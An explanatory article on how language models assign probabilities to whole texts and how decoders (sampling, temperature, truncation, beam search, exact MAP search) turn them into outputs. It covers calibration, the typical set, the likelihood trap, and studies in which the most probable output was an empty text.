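# The most probable output of a language model, and how decoding turns a predictor into an optimiser

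## How a language model assigns probability to whole texts, and what a decoder does with it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible text, usually as the continuation of a prompt. Its most probable output can be an empty text, even if its random samples read like competent prose.

In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the most probable translation under machine translation models and often got the empty sentence, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. Statisticians call the most probable outcome of a distribution its mode, so in those cases the mode was an empty text. A decoder is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into a text. Sampling and searching for the mode are different decoders applied to the same probabilities.

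### From tokens to whole texts

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. One entry in the vocabulary, the end token, marks a text as complete. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry, and these probabilities sum to 1. The end token gets a probability too, so the model also predicts whether the text stops at that point. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that the length of a text usually depends on when the end token happens to come up.

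The probability of a complete text $y$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and the last token $y_T$ is the end token. This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and a model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.8. After "Paris", it gives the end token 0.5 and a full stop 0.4. The complete text "Paris" then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the model gives the end token 0.9 after the full stop, "Paris." has probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288.

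Every factor is at most 1, so each further token lowers the running product or, if the token was certain, leaves it unchanged. A complete text is therefore never more probable than any sequence of tokens it begins with. But a short complete text can be less probable than a longer one, because it needs its end token early, where an end token may be improbable. If the model had given the end token 0.05 after "Paris" and the full stop 0.9, the probability of "Paris" as a complete text would have dropped to 0.04, and that of "Paris." would have risen to about 0.65.

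The product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A page of 500 tokens, at a typical probability of one quarter per token, has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, and the probability of a slightly longer page is below the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can hold. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each term is zero or negative, so a long text has a large negative log-probability even when every word is a sensible choice.

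### What training aims at

Pre-training adjusts a model to reduce its log-loss on a huge collection of human text. The log-loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the losses sum to minus the log-probability of the whole document, and reducing that sum makes the document more probable under the model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) starts from this decomposition.

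Average log-loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In a context where one token follows 70% of the time and another follows 30% of the time, a model that gives the first token probability $r$ and the second $1-r$ has an average loss of $-0.7 \ln r - 0.3 \ln(1-r)$. The loss is 0.61 at $r = 0.7$, 0.76 at $r = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $r = 0.99$. It is infinite at $r = 1$, where the model gives all the probability to the more common token.

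The same holds for distributions over whole texts. Write $d$ for the distribution that the data come from. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding*, to cut its title short, builds its notion of an accurate model on a standard identity, which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}\left[-\log p(y)\right] = H(d) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, p)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the data, is the average surprise that no model can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the data from the model, the average of $\log \frac{d(y)}{p(y)}$ over texts from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree on every text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) counts a model as accurate when this term is below a small amount per token. Log-loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of the data,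 including those of rare and useless texts, and it places no separate requirement on which text is most probable.

A predictor whose probabilities match frequencies in this way is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual definition, under which, for example, 70% of the predictions a model makes with confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is calibrated.

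Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the argument that real models are calibrated is weaker. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and a long training run should already have found such a simple improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. The argument therefore relies on the plausible assumption that pre-training finds them all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by multiplying all probabilities above a threshold by a common factor and examining how the loss changes.

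Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it and stops at the end token, so by the chain rule it produces a text $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. If one in a thousand training documents is a recipe, and the model has learned that frequency, about one sample in a thousand will be a recipe.

### How well calibrated real models are

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They drew 50 plain samples per question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but only a weak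 plurality of the samples gave it.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often worsens the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the average gap between the two in base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The gap rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained ones in their normal chat format. The increase varied widely between models. Qwen3 4B went from 0.04 to 0.24, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from 0.06 to 0.11. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little.

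The kind of loss used in training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that it was better calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers, which still uses log-loss, than after a later stage of Direct Preference Optimization, which uses a different loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is a single lineage, but the result fits the theory. Evidence on the newest commercial models is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

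Good calibration on short answers also does not guarantee good long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared a model's average log-loss on its own samples with its log-loss on human text. The two are equal in a perfect model. In base models of up to 72 billion parameters, log-loss per token on the model's own samples rose as the samples grew longer, while log-loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same drift in much smaller models.

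The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because the model generates each token from its own slightly wrong output. Scaling up helps very little with ordinary prose, because at the rate Cao and colleagues estimate, cutting the error tenfold would take about $10^{10}$ times as much data. Lowering the temperature (defined below) reduces the drift but raises log-loss on human text. Plain samples from a real model therefore follow the model's own distribution exactly but the data's distribution only approximately, which is one reason people use other decoders.

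### The common decoders

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder as first picking a distribution over the next token, then picking a token. Its example has three tokens, a, b and c, with raw scores of 3, 2 and 0. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the model's probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token at random using these probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding involves no randomness and takes the most probable token at every step, which here is always "a".

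Temperature sampling divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating them, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalising. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and the limit as $\tau$ approaches 0 is greedy decoding.

Truncation removes the less probable tokens and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread widely and fewer when it is concentrated. In the example, top-p sampling keeps a and b at a threshold of 0.9, but only a at 0.7.

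| Decoder | a | b | c | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.349 |

Beam search keeps several partial texts. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the $K$ results with the highest total probability, where $K$ is called the beam width. With $K = 1$ it is greedy decoding. A wider beam can find a more probable text that starts with a less probable token. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Trying to output the mode, exactly or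 approximately, is called MAP decoding (for "maximum a posteriori"), and greedy decoding and beam search are both approximate versions.

Best-of-N draws $N$ complete samples and returns the one with the highest score. The score may be the model's own probability for the text or come from another source, such as a second model trained to predict human ratings.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, usefully divide the methods in this list into local and global ones. Temperature and truncation are local because they reshape one next-token distribution at a time, without accounting for the text that could follow each token. Beam search and best-of-N with the model's probability as the score are global because they compare longer stretches of text, and both reach the mode if $K$ or $N$ grows without limit.

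### Every decoder is a new distribution

Each of these decoders defines a distribution $q$ over whole texts, which Welleck and colleagues call the generation distribution. A text's probability under $q$ is its long-run frequency when the decoder is run repeatedly on the same prompt. For a deterministic decoder, $q$ puts all its probability on one text. In most other cases $q$ can't be written down in full, but each run of the decoder draws a sample from it.

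The KL divergence, this time of $q$ from $p$, measures how far a decoder has moved from the model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every text. Of the decoders above, only plain sampling achieves this in general, though the others do so at settings that switch them off, such as a temperature of 1 or $N = 1$. The last column of the table gives the divergence for a single step in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For local decoders, the divergences of the individual steps add up over a text. If every step were like the one in the table, a decoder with a temperature of 0.5 would have a divergence of 9.4 nats from the model after 100 tokens.

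The order of $q$ and $p$ matters because the reverse divergence is infinite for greedy decoding and usually for truncation, since both give probability zero to texts that the model can produce. For a decoder that always outputs the same text $y$, the formula reduces to $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The divergence does not measure quality, so a large departure from $p$ may make the output better or much worse.

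### A toy model

A toy model illustrates the opening puzzle. Its vocabulary is 0, 1 and an end token. At the first step it stops with probability 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it generates exactly 100 tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then stops. The data follow the same distribution, with one blank document in 10,000 and 100 random tokens in each of the rest, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its log-loss is as low as possible.

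The empty text has probability 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is spread evenly over $2^{100}$ full texts, about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ of them, which leaves each with

$$0.9999 \times 2^{-100} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-31}$$

The natural log of the probability is −9.2 for the empty text and −69.3 for any full text. The empty text is the mode, and it is about $10^{26}$ times as probable as any full text.

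Plain sampling rarely produces the blank text, since 9,999 samples in 10,000 are full texts. A million samples would contain around 100 blanks, and the other 999,900 or so would almost certainly all be different.

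## Why the most probable text can be unlike anything the model normally writes

An outcome's surprisal measures how unexpected it is, and equals the negative logarithm of its probability. With base 2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one flip of a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit. The toy model's empty text has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, and each of its full texts has about 100. The most probable text, or mode, can be strange because it ends early, as the empty text does, but a strange mode can also occur when every text has the same length.

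### A biased coin

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the classic example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If each flip is a token, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because replacing any head with a tail multiplies the probability by 0.4/0.6.

| Heads in 100 flips | Number of such sequences | Probability of each | Surprisal of each (bits) | Probability of getting any of them |
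|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 73.7 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 99 | 100 | 4.4 × 10⁻²³ | 74.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 80 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 85.4 | 0.00001 |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 97.1 | 0.081 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 102.9 | 0.010 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 heads in a row is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet someone who completed a million runs of 100 flips every second would wait almost 500 million years, on average, to see all heads. Sequences with 60 heads turn up because there are so many of them.

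This mode is pure repetition, and it arises without noise in the data or an error in the model. A program that used the coin's exact probabilities would have the same mode. So if a search through a real language model finds a repetitive text, the repetition alone doesn't prove that the model has learned something false.

Welleck and colleagues use a coin with a 51% chance of heads. Over 100 flips, the most probable sequence (the mode) is all heads, though it is only about seven times as probable as a typical sequence. If the chance of heads falls to 49%, the mode becomes all tails, but the samples look much the same.

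### The typical set

The sequences that do turn up all have nearly the same surprisal. A flip of the 60% coin carries 0.971 bits on average, which is its entropy $H$, so 100 flips carry about 97 bits. The typical set consists of the sequences whose surprisal per flip is close to that average:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y) - H\right| < \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sequence and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the set consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads, and about 97% of runs fall in it. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of only 0.737 bits per flip, so it is outside the set unless the tolerance exceeds 0.234.

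For long sequences, the typical set holds almost all the probability and has roughly $2^{TH}$ members, because each member has a probability near $2^{-TH}$ and together they add up to nearly 1. For 100 flips that gives $2^{97}$. The formula is only a rough guide at this length. Counting the sequences with 50 to 70 heads exactly gives about $2^{99}$, because the least probable members are also the most numerous.

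The theorem assumes a process that runs indefinitely with unchanging statistics. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stops at an end token isn't such a process. For language models, the term therefore refers more loosely to the large group of texts with about the average log-probability, which includes nearly all samples. In the toy model, this group is the full texts. A real model may write anything from one line to ten pages, so the log-probabilities of its texts vary widely and the group has no clear boundary.

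One way round the problem is to treat each whole text as a single draw and look at large collections of independent samples, to which the theorem does apply. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) takes this route for aligned models, which developers have trained further to produce text that people prefer. In the ideal case such a model gives a text $y$ the probability

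$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the model before alignment, $r$ is a reward that stands for human preference, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over a collection gives

$$\overline{\log q} = \overline{\log p} + \frac{\overline{r}}{\beta} - \log Z$$

In nearly every large collection, the left-hand side is close to a constant, the negative entropy of $q$, so a collection whose texts were more probable before alignment must have a lower average reward. This trade-off applies to averages over many samples from one aligned model, and it doesn't rule out a single text that is both very probable and very good.

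### The most probable text and the most probable kind of text

Most people asked to guess the result of 100 flips of the 60% coin would say about 60 heads. The blog post *typicality addendum* (2020) explains that people intuitively ignore the order of the flips and consider only the number of heads. Sixty is the most probable number of heads, but the most probable single sequence is all heads.

The most probable kind of text depends on how one sorts texts into kinds, such as by length, topic, meaning or final answer. When texts in the toy model are sorted by length, those with 100 tokens together have 99.99% of the probability, but the mode has no tokens.

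A text can also look probable token by token without being the mode. The coin example doesn't show this, because heads is the most probable result of every flip, so greedy decoding produces the mode. In the toy model, the mode is the empty text, but greedy decoding always produces a full text. The empty text consists only of the end token, which is the least probable choice anywhere in the toy model, so someone checking the outputs token by token would judge the mode to be the unlikely one.

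*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (September 2026) explains separately why sampling doesn't produce the mode and why nobody would want it. The typical set explains only why sampling doesn't produce it. If a coin is biased towards heads, any particular sequence with 60 heads and some tails is even rarer than all heads, so rarity can't be what makes a text bad. The mode differs from samples because it lacks features that nearly all of them share, such as a fair number of tails or, in language, a normal length and some variety. The paper's reason for not wanting the mode is that a text made of the most probable word at every step is entirely predictable and carries almost no information. Experiments would have to show whether readers mind this.

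### How people rate probable text

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) gave the first 20 words of an article to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had it generate exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

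Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. At that point, the geometric mean probability of the tokens is about one in seven. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' 2015 season, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 soon began copying the prompt from the start. A continuation of a different prompt, at −229, was a jumble of broken names and stray characters. Zhang and colleagues call the fall in quality at high log-probabilities the likelihood trap. Plain sampling rarely reached this region because less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay above the cutoff.

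Fixing the length at 30 tokens keeps the effect of length on the ratings separate from the effect of probability. With free lengths, the most probable continuations would mostly have been the shortest ones. The fixed length also rules out the empty text, so the study doesn't test for early exits like the toy model's. The failure it found is more like the one in the coin example, a full-length text made of very predictable pieces.

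The curve's basic shape, with low ratings at both ends, is more believable than its exact position. It has only 20 points, each an average of five continuations. Raters also disagreed a good deal. In a follow-up on pairwise preferences, their agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Zhang and colleagues found absolute ratings, which the curve uses, even less consistent. The paper gives the number of qualified raters as 146 in one place and 136 in another. Nor is −58 a general cutoff, since almost no samples lay above it for some prompts and nearly half did for others.

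In another experiment Zhang and colleagues paired texts that had the same total log-probability but came from different decoders. Raters clearly preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples of equal probability, though for the other decoders tested the difference was unclear. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same product as two with 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second pair contains an unlikely word. That may be why the texts differed in quality, and it means that the probability of a whole text leaves out something readers care about. (The paper also proves that temperature applied token by token can't always reproduce temperature applied to whole texts.)

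GPT-2 is long out of date, but *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models still frequently fall into the trap in open-ended writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a set of 300 human ratings in which beam search scored lowest of the decoders, averaging 2.00 out of 5 against 3.26 for human text.

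### Does very probable text say too little?

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on how people communicate. A speaker wants to convey a message efficiently without overloading the listener. Text with very high surprisal is hard to process, and text with very low surprisal is dull because the listener could have predicted it. The paper proposes that human-sounding text should have a surprisal close to the entropy of natural language, and that text far above or below that should seem unnatural.

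They tested this with a GPT-2 model trained to write stories and a BART model trained to summarise news. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 plain samples. Crowdworkers then rated human-written texts and the output of several decoders, including greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, with 200 examples per decoder and task. The surprisal of the human texts and the top-rated machine texts clustered around the estimated entropy, while that of the worst-rated machine texts was mostly much lower. The pattern held when they divided surprisal by length, so short texts alone don't explain it. Texts with surprisal within one standard deviation of the entropy also had significantly higher average ratings than the rest.

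The evidence is weaker than it looks. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the proposed range, because most decoders favour probable text, so the experiment hardly tested the claim that surprising text is bad. Human text would also cluster around the entropy under a well-calibrated model, whatever people's reasons for writing as they do. The low ratings of very probable texts are better evidence, but these texts may also have been repetitive or generic, and the experiment doesn't show whether raters disliked the repetition or the lack of information.

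*Locally Typical Sampling* applies the same idea to every token. At each step, the rule ranks the possible tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the next-token distribution. It keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, then samples from those. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.5 bits, the most probable token has a surprisal of 1.3 bits, and the others have 3.3 bits each. The six are closer to the entropy, so at $\tau = 0.6$ the rule keeps all of them and drops the most probable token. When one token has a probability of 0.95, the rule keeps it first, much as top-p sampling would.

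Despite its name, the rule can produce texts well outside the typical set. For the 60% coin, heads has a surprisal 0.23 bits below the entropy, and tails has one 0.35 bits above it. Because heads is closer, the rule keeps only heads at any threshold up to 0.6 and produces a sequence of 100 heads. Meister and colleagues note that the two notions of typicality have no strong theoretical relationship in general.

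Their human raters gave the decoders similar scores. For stories, locally typical sampling scored 4.15 out of 5 at its best setting, top-p sampling scored 4.13 at its best, and human text scored 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage on repetition, which stayed near the human level over a wide range of thresholds, while top-k and top-p sampling needed more careful tuning.

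Meister and colleagues showed that in human text the gap between a word's surprisal and the entropy at that point centres on zero. Calibration alone would also produce that centre, so we need to know how often human words depart from it. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured this on five open models by counting the tokens in human texts that each decoder would have excluded. At $\tau = 0.9$, locally typical sampling excluded 8.8% of human tokens, the same share as top-p sampling at 0.9. At $\tau = 0.2$, the setting that had worked best for stories, it excluded 54.9%. Across the rules they tested, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed, roughly as expected if people's words were plain samples from the model. People seem to mix very predictable words with surprising ones, so a steady rate of information may describe human text on average over a passage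 but describes individual words poorly.

### Tasks with one right answer

If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, 100 heads in a row comes up in 37% of runs, so the mode is an ordinary sample. The same can happen when a question has one short answer. For the capital of France, the complete text "Paris" had a probability of 0.4. In such cases the mode is the output we want.

The information account is consistent with this if one measures entropy separately for each prompt, as Meister and colleagues did. After a question with an obvious answer, entropy is low, so an answer with low surprisal is as informative as expected. The simpler claim that very probable text conveys too little fails here, because surprisal measures how hard the text was for the model to predict, not how much the person who asked learns from it.

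Summarisation and translation lie between these short questions and storytelling. In the summarisation ratings from *Locally Typical Sampling*, beam search got the highest average, 4.35, against 4.32 for locally typical sampling and 4.31 for human summaries, but these differences are about the size of the standard errors. Translation models trained in the ordinary way tend to have low entropy at each step, so the most probable tokens, which beam search picks, are usually also locally typical. Welleck and colleagues cite a study of Llama 2 models in which beam search did well on translation and other tasks with a definite input and output.

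Even when a question has only one right answer, the most probable text can be wrong if it includes reasoning. Suppose 1,000 different derivations lead to the correct answer to a sum, each with a probability of 0.0006, and one stock derivation with a probability of 0.01 leads to a wrong answer. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, but the most probable text gives the wrong one. Grouping the texts by final answer and choosing the group with the highest total probability would give the correct answer.

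*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) compared the probability of answers with their correctness, as judged by a language model, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks covering school mathematics, science questions and mixed reasoning. Extremely improbable answers were mostly wrong, and raising the minimum log-probability quickly improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, up to a cutoff of about −2.5. The paper concludes that setting a minimum probability to filter out bad answers works better than maximising probability.

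Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search often returned an empty sentence in translation, even though translation should be one of the easier cases for the mode, since the source sentence fixes most of what the output should say. An empty translation conveys too little, but the information account doesn't explain why a model trained on real translations should find it more probable than a correct one. The coin example doesn't explain it either, since its mode is as long as any other sequence, but an early exit like the toy model's could.

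## What exact search found the most probable outputs to be

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can score them one by one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) still found the model's most probable translation for every sentence of a neural machine translation (NMT) test set. Their search rules out nearly all the possible texts without scoring them.

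### How the search works

The possible texts form a tree in which each branch adds one token. A depth-first search follows one branch as far as it is worth going, then backs up and tries the next.

1. Start with the probability of some complete text, such as the output of beam search. This is the score to beat.
2. At each partial text, try the end token first. If the resulting complete text beats the current score, it becomes the new best.
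3. Then try every other token. If the longer partial text is already less probable than the best complete text, drop it along with everything that could follow it. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the longer partial text.
4. When no branches are left, the best complete text is the mode.

Dropping texts in step 3 is safe because a text is never more probable than any partial text it begins with. Trying the end token first doesn't change the answer, but it often raises the score to beat early on, so the search can drop more texts.

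In the toy model, the search first tries the empty text, which has a probability of 0.0001, and then discards any partial text less probable than that. Each extra token halves the probability, so the search keeps a partial text of 13 tokens, at 0.00012, and discards one of 14, at 0.00006. The search ends after extending about 16,000 partial texts, having proved that none of the 10³⁰ full texts is more probable than the empty one.

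The same reasoning gives a general limit. Different partial texts of the same length can't both begin the same output, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If the mode has probability $\gamma$, no more than $1/\gamma$ partial texts of any one length can be at least as probable. For a mode at 0.0001 the limit is 10,000 per length, which a computer can manage, but for a mode at 10⁻³⁰ it is too large to be useful. The search is therefore fast when the mode is very probable, and very probable texts tend to be short. If we ban the empty text in the toy model, all the full texts tie and the search can't drop any of them.

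*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every model would also give fast solutions to many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof builds a model around a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables. The model writes $m$ random bits, one per variable, and checks whether they make the formula true. It stops if they do, and otherwise writes one more random bit before stopping. A text that satisfies the formula has probability $2^{-m}$ and any other text has half that, so the formula has a solution exactly when the mode satisfies it. Pruning doesn't help here, because all partial texts of the same length are equally probable until the last step. Fixing the length of the output doesn't make the general problem easier.

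Exact search is much easier than this with trained translation models. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) reports that exact search needed at most 1,000 runs of the model for about half the sentences translated. Some sentences needed around 100,000 runs, and none needed a million.

### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne tested a Transformer (the standard neural network design for language) trained to translate English into German on 2,169 English sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with a human reference. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the mode for a sentence.

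| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Widening the beam to 100 made beam search ten times slower and still left search errors on 53.6% of sentences. Most of these errors were fortunate because they avoided an empty translation. At width 10, beam search never returned an empty translation, so every sentence whose most probable translation was empty counts as a search error. It missed a non-empty most probable translation on only about 6% of the test set.

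The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. This helps to explain why the modes' total length was only 6% of the references', even though nearly half of the modes weren't empty.

The mode was empty for 47.7% of the sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one, and 25.8% with a larger and highly tuned Transformer. The larger Transformer also had the best BLEU score under beam search, 31.7, so empty modes might disappear as models improve.

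For *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained several English-German models whose BLEU scores with ordinary decoding all fell between 26.8 and 28.5. The share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty ranged from 0.93% to 64.7%. The highest rate came from a standard Transformer. Making it wider brought the rate down to 44.7%, and removing label smoothing, a training technique that shifts a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others, brought it down to 34.9%. The lowest rate came from a model whose training data included machine translations of the source sentences. This rate therefore depends heavily on the training recipe and is a poor guide to how well a model translates with an ordinary decoder.

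Yan and colleagues also extended the search to find the ten most probable translations. Even with strong Transformers, ranking these ten by probability matched ranking them by quality about as well as a random order would. Skipping the empty translation and taking the next most probable one is therefore not a reliable fix.

### Forcing a longer translation

Stahlberg and Byrne tried several ways of controlling length. They first required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source. This ruled out the empty text, but many of the new most probable translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The model assigned higher probabilities to short translations in general, and the empty one was just the extreme case.

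Fixing the length exactly worked much better, and the most probable translation then scored at least as well as the beam search output. On the sentences used for this test, beam search scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search also scored 37.0 when the length was fixed to that of the beam search output, and 37.9 when it was fixed to that of the human reference.

They also tested length normalisation, a common fix that divides a text's log-probability by its length. This breaks the pruning rule, because adding a very probable token can raise the normalised score, so they kept a separate score to beat for each length. On the same sentences, exact search scored 36.4 BLEU with normalisation and 27.2 without it.

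Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length but leaves a deeper fault in the model, since exact search with length normalisation scored 36.4, still below the 37.0 of plain beam search. A difference of 0.6 points seems weak evidence for that conclusion. Beam search with the same normalisation scored 36.3, so exact search did no harm when both methods accounted for length.

The minimum-length experiment covers only 73% of the test set, and the other length experiments cover only 48.3%. Exact search is much slower with a length constraint than without one, and Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The sentences that remained were probably the easier ones.

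### Exact modes of larger models

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) applied the same search to models with 7 billion parameters. Memory was the main obstacle. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and a search hundreds of tokens deep would need a full copy of these results at every level. Their version stores only the newest token's results at each level. It rebuilds the full copy only if the search returns to that level to try a second branch, which often doesn't happen.

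They ran it on five models. Two were small: a Chinese-English translation model and a version of GPT-2 trained to write the last sentence of a story. The other three were Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. These three received the same 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
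| MarianMT | Chinese-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Ending a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

The base LLaMA model had the highest rate of empty modes, though it is 20 times the size of the story model. This may be partly because it received instructions in Alpaca's prompt format without being trained to answer them. Fine-tuning on full responses made empty modes much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

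Sampling from these models would rarely produce an empty answer. The geometric mean probability of an empty answer across the prompts was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. LLaMA's figure is close to the toy model's 1 in 10,000.

Emptiness seemed to be the only problem with the two small models' modes, but the LLaMA family had other degenerate modes. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most probable answer was the placeholder "nooutput" in angle brackets. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When the prompt was a message to the family about keeping the cats away from a new puppy, LLaMA's mode was an exact copy of it. Yoshida and colleagues attribute such modes to rare bad examples in the training data, which could produce them even in a perfect model.

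Whether the mode was empty depended heavily on the kind of question. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for questions with one short answer, such as the name of Google's email service. Alpaca's mode was non-empty for a request to name the first British instrumental to top the US charts, but empty for a question about how to start explaining mathematics to children.

### The best text of a given length

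Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable text of a fixed length. This was feasible only for the two small models and for lengths of up to 12 tokens, because ruling out shorter texts lowers the score to beat, so the search can no longer drop branches early.

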